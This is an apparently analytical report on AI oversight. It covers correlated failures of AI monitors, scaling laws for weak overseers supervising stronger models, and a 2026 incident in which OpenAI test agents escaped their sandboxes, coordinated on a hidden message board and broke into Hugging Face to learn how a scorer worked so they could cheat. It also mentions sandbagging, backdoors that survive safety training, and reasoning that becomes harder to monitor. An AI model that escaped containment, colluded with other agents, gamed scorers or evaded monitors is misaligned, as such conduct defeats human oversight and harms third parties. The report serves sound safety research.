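Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs averaged about 173 failures, so voting would look much less effective. When two programs in a group had made the circle mistake, they outvoted the third even if it was correct.

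### Why a third monitor may add almost nothing

Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of harmful acts. If their misses are independent, 0.01% of the acts get past both. Now suppose a tenth of each monitor's misses have a cause that affects every monitor, such as a misleading sentence in the guidelines they all follow. Every monitor then misses the same 0.1% of the acts. Each monitor misses another 0.9% for reasons of its own, and about 0.008% of the acts get past both monitors this way. In total, about 0.11% of the acts get past both, eleven times as many as when the misses are independent.

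| Number of monitors | Harmful acts in a million that all miss, with no common cause | If 1% of misses have a common cause | If 10% of misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 198 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1 | 101 | 1,001 |

In the last column, a third monitor catches only 80 more harmful acts per million. Halving the rate of misses with a common cause would let the original two catch about 490 more. Monitors can miss the same acts even when they have no information about each other, unlike nuclear guards who leave the checking to one another.

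Researchers usually report shared errors as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if two models always err together. If two monitors each miss a share p of harmful acts, the share they both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p). If p is 1%, a correlation of 0.1 gives the same 0.11% as before. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 0.5%, so adding the second monitor only halves the number of missed acts.

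### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models from different companies make different mistakes. They used answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, the other 71 models and about 14,000. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

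On the smaller leaderboard this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models built on the same architecture.

More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. According to their statistical model of the smaller leaderboard, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would share about 74% of their wrong answers, compared with 60% for an average pair.

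Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. They then simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, where each firm used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so rejecting them was not necessarily a mistake.

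The 60% figure is easy to misapply to monitoring because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A monitor usually has only two possible verdicts, harmful or harmless, so two monitors that are both wrong about an act must have given the same verdict. A company needs to know how often both are wrong, which the 60% figure doesn't measure. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so better models may share mistakes because they have both ruled out the implausible options.

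*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar two models' mistakes were, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracy. It divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so question difficulty explained little of the trend.

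Goel and colleagues also studied models as judges, a role close to a monitor's. Nine models marked written answers as right or wrong without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the same test and the small Qwen model 41%. The preference remained when the researchers accounted for accuracy.

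If this carries over to monitoring, a company that uses one of its own models to monitor another, as OpenAI does with its coding agents, has a reason to add a monitor from another developer. A judge that shares a model's misconceptions will tend to approve work based on them.

### A forecasting result that is weaker than it looks

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026) reported a much larger correlation. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. Spiro concluded that the three were effectively one forecaster with some noise.

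The measure cannot support that conclusion. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters answering the same question have the same outcome subtracted from their forecasts, so their errors are correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated.

Random forecasts show how strong this effect is. Suppose each event has a 50% chance of happening and two people each pick a probability between 0 and 1 at random. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast has a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75. That is almost as high as the correlation among the three models, even though the two people guessed at random.

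The models may still share misconceptions about the future, since all three tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen. But the 0.77 figure is not good evidence of how much their misconceptions overlap.

### Newer models and the answer key

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models from three different companies as judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each decided which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs from a general benchmark, they agreed with the reference answers 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

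Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation was only 0.20 among five weaker judges, which averaged 66% accuracy, and 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a weaker one. That seems encouraging for AI control, which often uses a weaker model as a monitor. But combining more judges didn't improve accuracy. Six leading models and five weaker ones voted correctly on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different companies by themselves.

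On 300 pairs from a second dataset, which concerned safety, the three judges averaged 71% accuracy, with a correlation of 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, so using all three was no better than using one.

Wrong reference answers could account for much of this pattern. When a reference answer is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. A few wrong reference answers hardly matter for weak judges, which make many real mistakes, but they may account for a large share of the apparent mistakes of very accurate judges.

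Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong and the judges' real mistakes are independent. Two judges that each score 92% against this key would have an error correlation of 0.56, the figure that Hossain and colleagues measured. Two judges that each score 66% would have a correlation of only 0.03. A small number of wrong reference answers could therefore create an apparent link between capability and shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong answers to the key barely changed the correlation among their weaker judges, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because the same calculation predicts little change for weak judges. Rechecking the pairs that all the leading models seemed to get wrong could settle the question.

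*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with correlations of about 0.64 to 0.83 depending on the method. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the reference answers, but removing those questions changed the average error by only about 5%, so the answer key was not the main problem. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families, so buying monitors from several companies may give less protection than it appears to.

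How a model writes may be a better guide to its mistakes than who made it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the writing of 38 models in pairs, testing how well a file-compression program could exploit patterns common to both models' texts. Beyond the number expected by chance, the pairs with the most different writing shared about half as many wrong answers as the pairs with the most similar writing. The link was modest once the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy and how similar their texts were in meaning. But a company could still use a test of this kind to shortlist monitors before it has seen any of them fail.

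### Three monitors are not three pairs

A company that uses more than two monitors can't work out their combined miss rate from how often each pair fails together. Suppose three monitors each miss 1% of harmful acts, and every pair jointly misses 0.1%. If all the pairs miss the same acts, 0.1% of harmful acts get past all three monitors. If each pair misses different acts, the third monitor always catches what the other two miss, so none get past all three.

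Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this in general and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations had predicted about 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Even 3% would mean that the models, which came from 21 providers, had some blind spots in common, unless the problems or the marking were at fault.

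### From exam questions to harmful acts

Apart from the safety dataset, these results come from exam questions, résumés, forecasts and general judgments of quality. A model may answer a chemistry question wrongly because it lacks a fact that other models also lack, but a monitor may miss a harmful act because it was given too little of the work to review or because its alert threshold was too high. The company can change the threshold and the amount of work reviewed without changing the model, and it can give two monitors different information. It can also pair a monitor with a limit on permissions, which isn't a language model and so doesn't share a language model's misconceptions.

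Models also make different mistakes about harmful material. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested small models that sorted text into harmful and harmless. Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% of the harmful text but wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless text. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged only 10% of the harmless text but missed 54% of the harmful text. These differences don't establish that the two models would correct each other's mistakes. One may simply flag text more readily than the other, and the same texts could still be the hardest for both to classify.

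A scheming model could also make joint misses more common than they are in exams, because it can look for acts that every monitor misses, while exam questions don't adapt to whoever takes them.

To find out whether monitors share blind spots, researchers would need a large set of acts that people have confirmed to be harmful or harmless. They would set each monitor to produce no more false alarms than a company's reviewers could handle, record which harmful acts it missed, and count those that every monitor missed. Repeating the test with several generations of models, both as monitors and as the source of the harmful acts, would show whether the share of harmful acts missed by every monitor changes with capability. Researchers would also have to search for shared blind spots deliberately, since a random sample may contain few acts that reveal them.

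The set would have to be large. If two monitors each miss 1% of harmful acts, both would miss about one act in 10,000 if their misses were independent, and about eleven if a tenth of each monitor's misses had a common cause. With 1,000 acts, researchers would expect about one joint miss in the common-cause case, too few to distinguish it from independence. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate was below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 harmful acts with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli's objection to testing flight software therefore applies here, though a company could still detect a large overlap with a much smaller test.

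The most direct evidence so far is less worrying than the exam results. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) compared 24 AI monitors and found that the more skilled ones agreed more because they recognised the same harmful acts. It found no clear rise in the errors they shared.

### Fewer joint errors than before, but more than expected

Independence is one of the five assumptions of AI control, and for this one researchers have measured the link with capability directly instead of inferring it from accidents in other fields. On exam questions, more capable models make mistakes that are more alike. But capable models also make fewer mistakes, so two capable monitors wouldn't necessarily miss more than two weak ones.

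On Hossain and colleagues' general benchmark, better judges would be wrong together much less often, but assuming that their errors were independent would underestimate joint errors by a larger factor. The judges' accuracy and correlation imply that two of the weaker judges would both be wrong on about 16% of the pairs, and two of the three leading judges on about 5%. Assuming independence would give about 12% for the weaker judges, which is somewhat too low, and 0.6% for the leading ones, which is more than seven times too low.

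If monitors follow the same pattern, upgrading them would make joint misses less likely, but multiplying their individual miss rates would become a less reliable way to estimate that risk. A company that relied on this estimate might give its agents more access because the estimated risk was so small. It could avoid the error by measuring joint misses directly.

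## Experiments in which weaker models oversee stronger ones

A company that measures how often its monitors fail together learns how well they oversee its current model. The next model will probably be more capable, and the monitors may have to stay weak enough to trust. Researchers in scalable oversight study how a weaker overseer, whether a person or an AI model, can supervise a stronger model.

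*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how an overseer's chances of winning against an opponent change as the capability gap between them grows. The estimates come from four overseer-versus-opponent games played by up to 14 language models.

### Ratings as in chess

Engels and colleagues gave each model two chess-style ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as opponent, and chose the ratings that best fitted the results of all the pairings. The overseer's predicted chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400)), where gap is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's.

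| Opponent's lead in rating points | 10^(gap/400) | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 200 | 3.2 | 24% |
| 400 | 10 | 9% |
| 800 | 100 | 1% |

The 400 in the formula is a convention from chess. Every 400 points of advantage multiplies either side's odds of winning by ten, so an overseer 400 points ahead wins 91% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They expected skill at any game to depend on general ability in three phases. At first, a player is so bad that a little more ability makes no difference, as with a toddler at chess. Above some level, skill rises in a straight line with general ability. Eventually it levels off, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw and more ability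 doesn't help.

They checked this on a counting game with a known winning strategy. Players take turns adding a number from one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings went through all three phases, though the curve fit some of the weaker models poorly.

The slope of the middle phase measures how much a model's skill at the game rises with its general ability. If the slope is 2, a model that gains 100 points of general ability gains 200 points at the game.

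### A smooth decline that can look sudden

Suppose a company keeps the same overseer while it releases stronger and stronger models. The overseer starts 400 rating points ahead and wins 91% of the time. If each new model is rated 100 points higher than the last, the overseer's chance of winning falls to 85%, 76%, 64%, 50%, 36%, 24%, 15% and finally 9%. No single release lowers that chance by more than about 14 percentage points, so the company has several opportunities to notice the decline and respond. If one release adds all 800 points, the chance falls from 91% to 9% at once, even though the relationship between rating gap and win rate is the same.

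The rating curve has no fixed limit beyond which the safeguard fails completely, unlike the overloaded review queue. Failure looks sudden only if a single generation of models moves across much of the curve.

But Engels and colleagues partly assumed this smoothness, because neither the rating formula nor the straight lines they fitted to the ratings can produce a jump. If overseers' performance had suddenly collapsed at some level of ability, the results would have fallen far from the lines, and in most cases they did not. This is evidence against a sudden collapse within the range of models tested, but not beyond it.

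The end of the flat first phase could also surprise a company, because an opponent's skill might stay the same through several generations and then start to rise. If the slope is then 3, the next 100 points of general ability add 300 points of skill, and the win rate of an evenly matched overseer falls from 50% to 15%. The company could not have predicted where the rise would begin from the overseer's record during the flat phase.

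A small drop in an overseer's chance of winning one game can also greatly reduce its chance of winning many in a row. Engels and colleagues point out that if oversight happens at regular intervals and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control falls exponentially over time. An overseer with an 800-point lead wins 99% of single games but will probably lose at least one of its first 70. With a 400-point lead, it wins 91% but will probably lose at least one of its first eight.

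### Who gained more from added ability

The four games gave different results.

| Game | The overseer's task | Overseer's rating as general ability rose | Opponent's rating as general ability rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify one secret enemy in a group of six | Rose more steeply | Rose |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Rose | Stayed flat |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden flaw in a program | Rose slightly | Rose steeply |
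| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Rose | Stayed mostly flat |

In three of the games, then, the overseer gained more from added ability than the opponent did. When the two gain at different rates, making both more capable can make oversight easier or harder even if the capability gap stays the same. Suppose an overseer and its opponent are evenly matched, the overseer's slope is 1 and the opponent's is 0.5. If both gain 200 points of general ability, the overseer ends up 100 points ahead in the game and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 64%. If the slopes were reversed, its chance would fall to 36%.

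Backdoor Code, which Engels and colleagues modelled on earlier work by Greenblatt, Shlegeris and others, was the exception. The opponent had to hide a flaw in a program that still passed its usual tests, and the overseer had to say whether the program contained one. Stronger opponents did better only because they more often produced a flaw that worked. The overseer was no more likely to miss a working flaw if a stronger model had written it.

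So even the game that favoured the opponent mostly shows weak models failing at a difficult programming task. It doesn't show that harmful acts become harder to recognise as models improve. If stronger opponents do better only because they fail at the task less often, their results should stop improving once they can do it every time. The flaws were also simple, and people could often spot them easily, so the game is weak evidence about an expert attack on a large codebase.

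Debate favored the overseer in a different way. Two models argued for opposite answers to a question, and the overseer judged between them. Greater persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer as much as the one with the wrong answer, so the researchers expected the debaters' ratings to stay flat. This protection would disappear if both debaters were secretly working against the judge. Judges with more general ability performed better on three of the four sets of questions, but hardly any better on the fourth.

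Wargames is the hardest to interpret because all its events were fictional. One model played an AI trying to escape from its company, and another played the monitor. A third model, always Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated events and decided after five turns whether the AI had escaped. The opponents' flat ratings may partly reflect this narrator's tendencies. The same invented scientist appeared in 12% of the stories.

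### Chains of overseers

If a trusted model is too weak to oversee a powerful one directly, a company could try using a chain of models. The trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If that model passes, it oversees the next, and so on up to the model the company wants to use. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. They calculated how well it would work but did not run any chains.

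Shorter steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Extra steps help only if the overseer has an advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and the best number of steps grows with the width of the gap. When both slopes are 1, the chance that a chain of n steps succeeds is

[1/(1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

where D is the total gap in general ability and A is the overseer's built-in advantage.

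Suppose D and A are both 400. In a single step, the advantage cancels the gap, so the overseer succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each overseer faces an opponent only 200 points more capable, so the advantage puts it 200 points ahead and it succeeds 76% of the time. Both steps succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

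| Steps across a 400-point gap | No built-in advantage | Advantage of 400 points | Advantage of 800 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 94% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 93% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 37% | 90% |

When overseers have no advantage, adding steps makes oversight more likely to fail, because each overseer is weaker than its opponent and a longer chain creates more chances for one to lose.

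Chains help more when the gap is wide. With an advantage of 400 points and a gap of 1,200, a single step succeeds 1% of the time. Six steps, the best number, succeed 19% of the time, but no company should rely on a safeguard that fails four times in five. Doubling the advantage to 800 points raises the six-step success rate to 83%, a far larger gain than any choice of chain length provides.

The calculation treats the steps as independent, but real steps may not be. For example, neighbouring models may share misconceptions. Engels and colleagues accept that such dependence could make a chain either weaker or stronger than the formula predicts. They also assume that a model that passes its check is safe to use as an overseer, but a scheming model that passed could then approve its successors.

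### Success rates at a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues then applied the calculation to their own games, using the slopes they had measured and the best number of steps. They estimated that at a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates were generally lower for wider gaps.

Debate's 51.7% at this gap is hardly better than chance, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In the other games, by contrast, a player who acts at random almost never wins.

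The largest gap between any two models was 274 points, between a version of GPT-4o rated 1377 and a small Llama model rated 1103. At that gap, voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 83% of the time. To make predictions for a 400-point gap, the researchers extended their fitted lines beyond the data and assumed that neither side's skill would level off. Oversight would do better than they predicted if opponents' skill levelled off first, and worse if overseers' skill did.

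Chatbot Arena is also a crude measure of ability, because voters may like a friendly style or a neat layout as much as good reasoning. A monitor needs to notice harmful acts, which is a different skill from writing answers that people like.

Engels and colleagues used models available between February and April 2025 and instructed them to play the opponent. They would have preferred to train models to behave as adversaries, but could not train many of the commercial ones. A rate of 9.4% in a role-playing game is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that a company would keep control of a real model. The comparison between games is more useful because it shows that the same capability gap can matter much more in one kind of oversight than another.

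### Newer models and the value of a critic

Two papers from 2026 cite these games as evidence that oversight gets worse as the gap widens, but test different questions themselves. One of them, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), used more recent models. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In some trials, another copy of the strong model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed. The researchers scored the judges on a scale of 0 to 100 that gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

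| Strong model and judge | Problems each solved alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |

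The critic helped in the two pairings with the widest gaps, so a wide gap did not by itself make the critic useless. But those two pairings worked on logic puzzles and the other three on programming, and five pairings are too few to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the task. The +14.0 for the larger Qwen pairing also fell to +7.3 when the judge got simpler instructions.

Elasky and colleagues found a better explanation, which is that the critic helped only when it could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairings that benefited, judges nearly always worked through the problem themselves. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge did this in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead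 of testing it, which resembles the shirking that Sagan feared among nuclear guards.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument changed very few verdicts, so a company could save money by asking for one critique instead of running a full debate.

This arrangement would need changes before it could be used for AI control, because the critic was a copy of the model it reviewed. If that model were scheming, the critic might approve its work. A judge that checks every claim would have some protection against false objections, but less against a critic that kept quiet about a flaw.

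### People as overseers

People are the final check in most plans for AI control, and the evidence on how well they do this is mixed. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. The participants could discuss each question with the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong but did not help overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

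In an earlier and more encouraging experiment, from 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that this was probably partly because the people knew things the model didn't.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose people know the answers to 30% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guess the rest, so they get 65% right on their own. The model gets 75% right, regardless of which questions people know. If people answer when they know and accept the model's answer when they don't, together they get 82.5% right without judging any of the model's arguments. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy gets 96.5%. People then add only 1.5 percentage points to the model's accuracy instead of 7.5, and all the remaining mistakes are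 on questions they don't know the answer to.

A good result with today's models may fade as models learn what their overseers know. To find out whether people can oversee a model, researchers have to test them on questions where they don't know more than the model, and compare them with people who accept whatever the model says.

A more recent experiment had more favorable results for human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions before judges of varying ability, including people with no expertise in the subject. Debate led people to correct their judgments but did not do the same for weaker AI models, even though people were among the judges furthest below the debaters on the study's measure of capability. Oversight seems to depend on what the overseer does with an argument as well as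 on how capable it is, which Elasky and colleagues also found.

This complicates a company's plan to replace scarce human reviewers with weaker trusted models. The two may respond differently to the same evidence, so testing one doesn't show how well the other would perform.

### Larger models are not always harder to oversee

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), the other 2026 paper that cites the four games, reviews how different risks change with model size. Some grow. Larger models are more inclined to flatter their users, for instance, and hidden faults planted in them are harder to remove by training. Other risks shrink or show no clear trend. In one study that Canale cites, models were trained under the supervision of a lie detector that caught 99% of lies, and undetected deception fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion.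 The trend did not hold when the detector was much less accurate.

Canale proposes measuring each risk separately and models the effort needed to keep a risk below a fixed level as aN^α, where N is the model's size, a is a constant and α determines how fast the effort grows. A model ten times as large takes about three times the effort if α is 0.5 and about 32 times if α is 1.5. In tests on Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Canale estimated α at about zero for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes.

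These figures concern alignment, not containment. But Canale also proves that when the effort required is the sum of several such terms, measurements on small models will underestimate how fast it grows for large ones. Suppose one part of the effort is 100N^0.5 and another is N^1.5. As N goes from 1 to 10, the total rises from 101 to 348, and almost all of it comes from the slow-growing part. Extrapolating that growth to N = 1,000 as a single power law gives about 4,100. The true total is about 34,800, because the fast-growing part now makes up most of it.

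The forecast can fail this way even if every safeguard holds and the curve stays smooth. It fails because the part that matters later was too small to notice earlier. Engels and colleagues' straight lines could mislead a company in a similar way if a second, faster-growing skill became important in models more capable than those they tested.

### What the overseer can see, and how hard the opponent tries

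An overseer's built-in advantage depends heavily on what it can see. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a stronger model, o3-mini, for cheating on programming tasks by reading o3-mini's written reasoning. This could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs. In the games' terms, access to the reasoning raises the overseer's rating without making it more capable.

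Changes in training can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, even if the model is no more capable. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a Google safety document on a small training run in which direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, rather than greater capability, made that reasoning less informative. A company that tests its monitors only when capability rises would miss such a change, so it should also repeat the test whenever it changes how it trains.

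Even a well-designed test can overrate the overseer if the opposing model performs below its full ability. Testers may fail to draw out that ability, or the model may recognise the test and hold back. Suppose a company's tests place its overseer 400 points ahead, so the company expects the overseer to stop 91% of harmful attempts. If the opposing model is really 200 points better than it appeared, the overseer will stop 76%, and if it is 400 points better, the overseer will stop only half.

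Testers also do better when they know what they are looking for. Canale planted a hidden fault in Qwen models of five sizes. Training that targeted the known trigger removed the fault with at most 256 examples, but the fault survived general safety training at four of the five sizes. The smallest of these models had only half a billion parameters, so untargeted training can fail even on a weak model.

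A company can allow for such errors by requiring a larger margin. If it wants to stop 91% of harmful attempts and thinks its tests could underrate the opponent by 400 points, it needs an overseer that scores 800 points above the opponent in those tests.

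## The AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

Testers measure what a model can do at its best by giving it hard tasks and switching off safeguards that would limit it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills this way in July 2026 when AI agents escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists when staff received alerts and what they decided after each one.

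### Eight weeks of signs

The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI did not intend most of them to communicate or use the internet. But they needed software packages, and many got these from one shared internal service. During training in May, agents began leaving notes for one another on that service, which became an improvised message board.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
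|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
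| 5 July | The shared service had failed under heavy use, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the gaps they knew of. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
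| 19 July | The security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and announced its role on 21 July |

The table omits the break-in because nobody at OpenAI noticed it at the time. Agents regained internet access early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. They first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and kept widening their access until 13 July. Hugging Face discovered the attack first and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

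The alert on 19 July was about agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out what its models had done. In the hours between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the security tool's own sensors, so the tool was hardly independent of the agents it monitored.

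### Hidden links between agents

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to work alone, had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main board in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

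This was what Perrow called interactive complexity. OpenAI had set up the package service to deliver software, but it also connected agents that were supposed to be separate. Training created a less obvious link. The research model behind most of the attack had trained in May and June, while agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for unauthorised workarounds. OpenAI rebuilt the service in July, which erased the old messages, but the model kept what it had learned, and its agents had a new board running within three days.

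The agents were also tightly coupled. More than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours of its first message. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised an attack on Hugging Face as outside its task and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But METR found that by the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of agents then active on the board had joined the attack. Vaid had shown the same kind of influence through a shared record in smaller experiments with harmless tasks.

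Many of the agents also had the same reason to cheat, because they were working on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks, some of which may be impossible, made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

The agents quickly worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they expected OpenAI's automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents did most of this damage while trying to defeat a check that the scorer did not make.

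OpenAI's staff had far more time to intervene than the agents' speed suggests, and far more than Spain's grid operators, who had less than half a minute. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test at any time if they had accepted a delay. Even after the agents regained internet access, three days passed before they extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face.

### A normal accident, a slow drift or a plain mistake

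The think-tank commentary *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) applies Perrow's theory to the incident. It compares the attack with the Morris worm, which a graduate student released in 1988 to gauge the size of the early internet and which accidentally disabled about 6,000 computers. The worm led to the founding of a national response team within weeks, though similar teams elsewhere took many years to build up. The commentary argues that such accidents are inevitable as systems grow more complicated and that people should treat the ones they can understand as a gift, a far more hopeful view than Perrow's own.

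Perrow's theory explains why nobody had planned for the message board. But a normal accident baffles the people in charge until it is too late, and OpenAI's responders already knew on 27 June that agents were using the board and which test they came from. Perrow excluded Chernobyl and Challenger from the category because he considered them avoidable, and this accident probably doesn't belong in it either. The commentary appeared nine days before OpenAI's technical report, so it could not use the report's account of that June decision.

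The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a slower process behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. As Barkett and colleagues summarise it, engineers had documented damage to the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights, and each time a shuttle came back safely, the damage looked more acceptable. By the night before the last launch, the burden of proof had shifted, so people who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and it can happen without reckless managers when competent people grow used to a warning sign.

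Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies have the conditions for the same drift: commercial pressure, confidence based on past success, weak outside oversight, and an organisation that keeps safety information from the people who need it. The last condition fits OpenAI well. One team saw the problem in May, on-call staff saw it in June, and the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know what the message board meant. They fixed a security fault without realising that their models' behaviour was also a problem.

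The gradual part is harder to find. NASA's engineers saw damaged seals over several years, whereas OpenAI's warnings came within six weeks and apparently reached different people each time. OpenAI's account of 27 June gives no reason for the advice to let the test continue. The staff may have seen so many agents probing their surroundings that one more case looked routine, as Vaughan would expect, or they may have misjudged something new.

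Barkett and colleagues mention the incident only briefly, and they concede that "consistency is not proof". They suggest looking at when a company revises its safety rules. Revisions should follow new safety information if the company is learning, and competitors' moves if normalization is occurring. OpenAI tightened its rules after the attack, which looks like learning, but almost any company would have done the same after such a public failure. A better test will be whether OpenAI changes its rules the next time a rival takes the lead.

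Ordinary mistakes alone explain much of what happened. OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning for most of its internal coding agents and in many training runs, but not in these tests. Many agents shared one set of credentials for the package service. Staff knew that agents had broken the rules and let the test go on.

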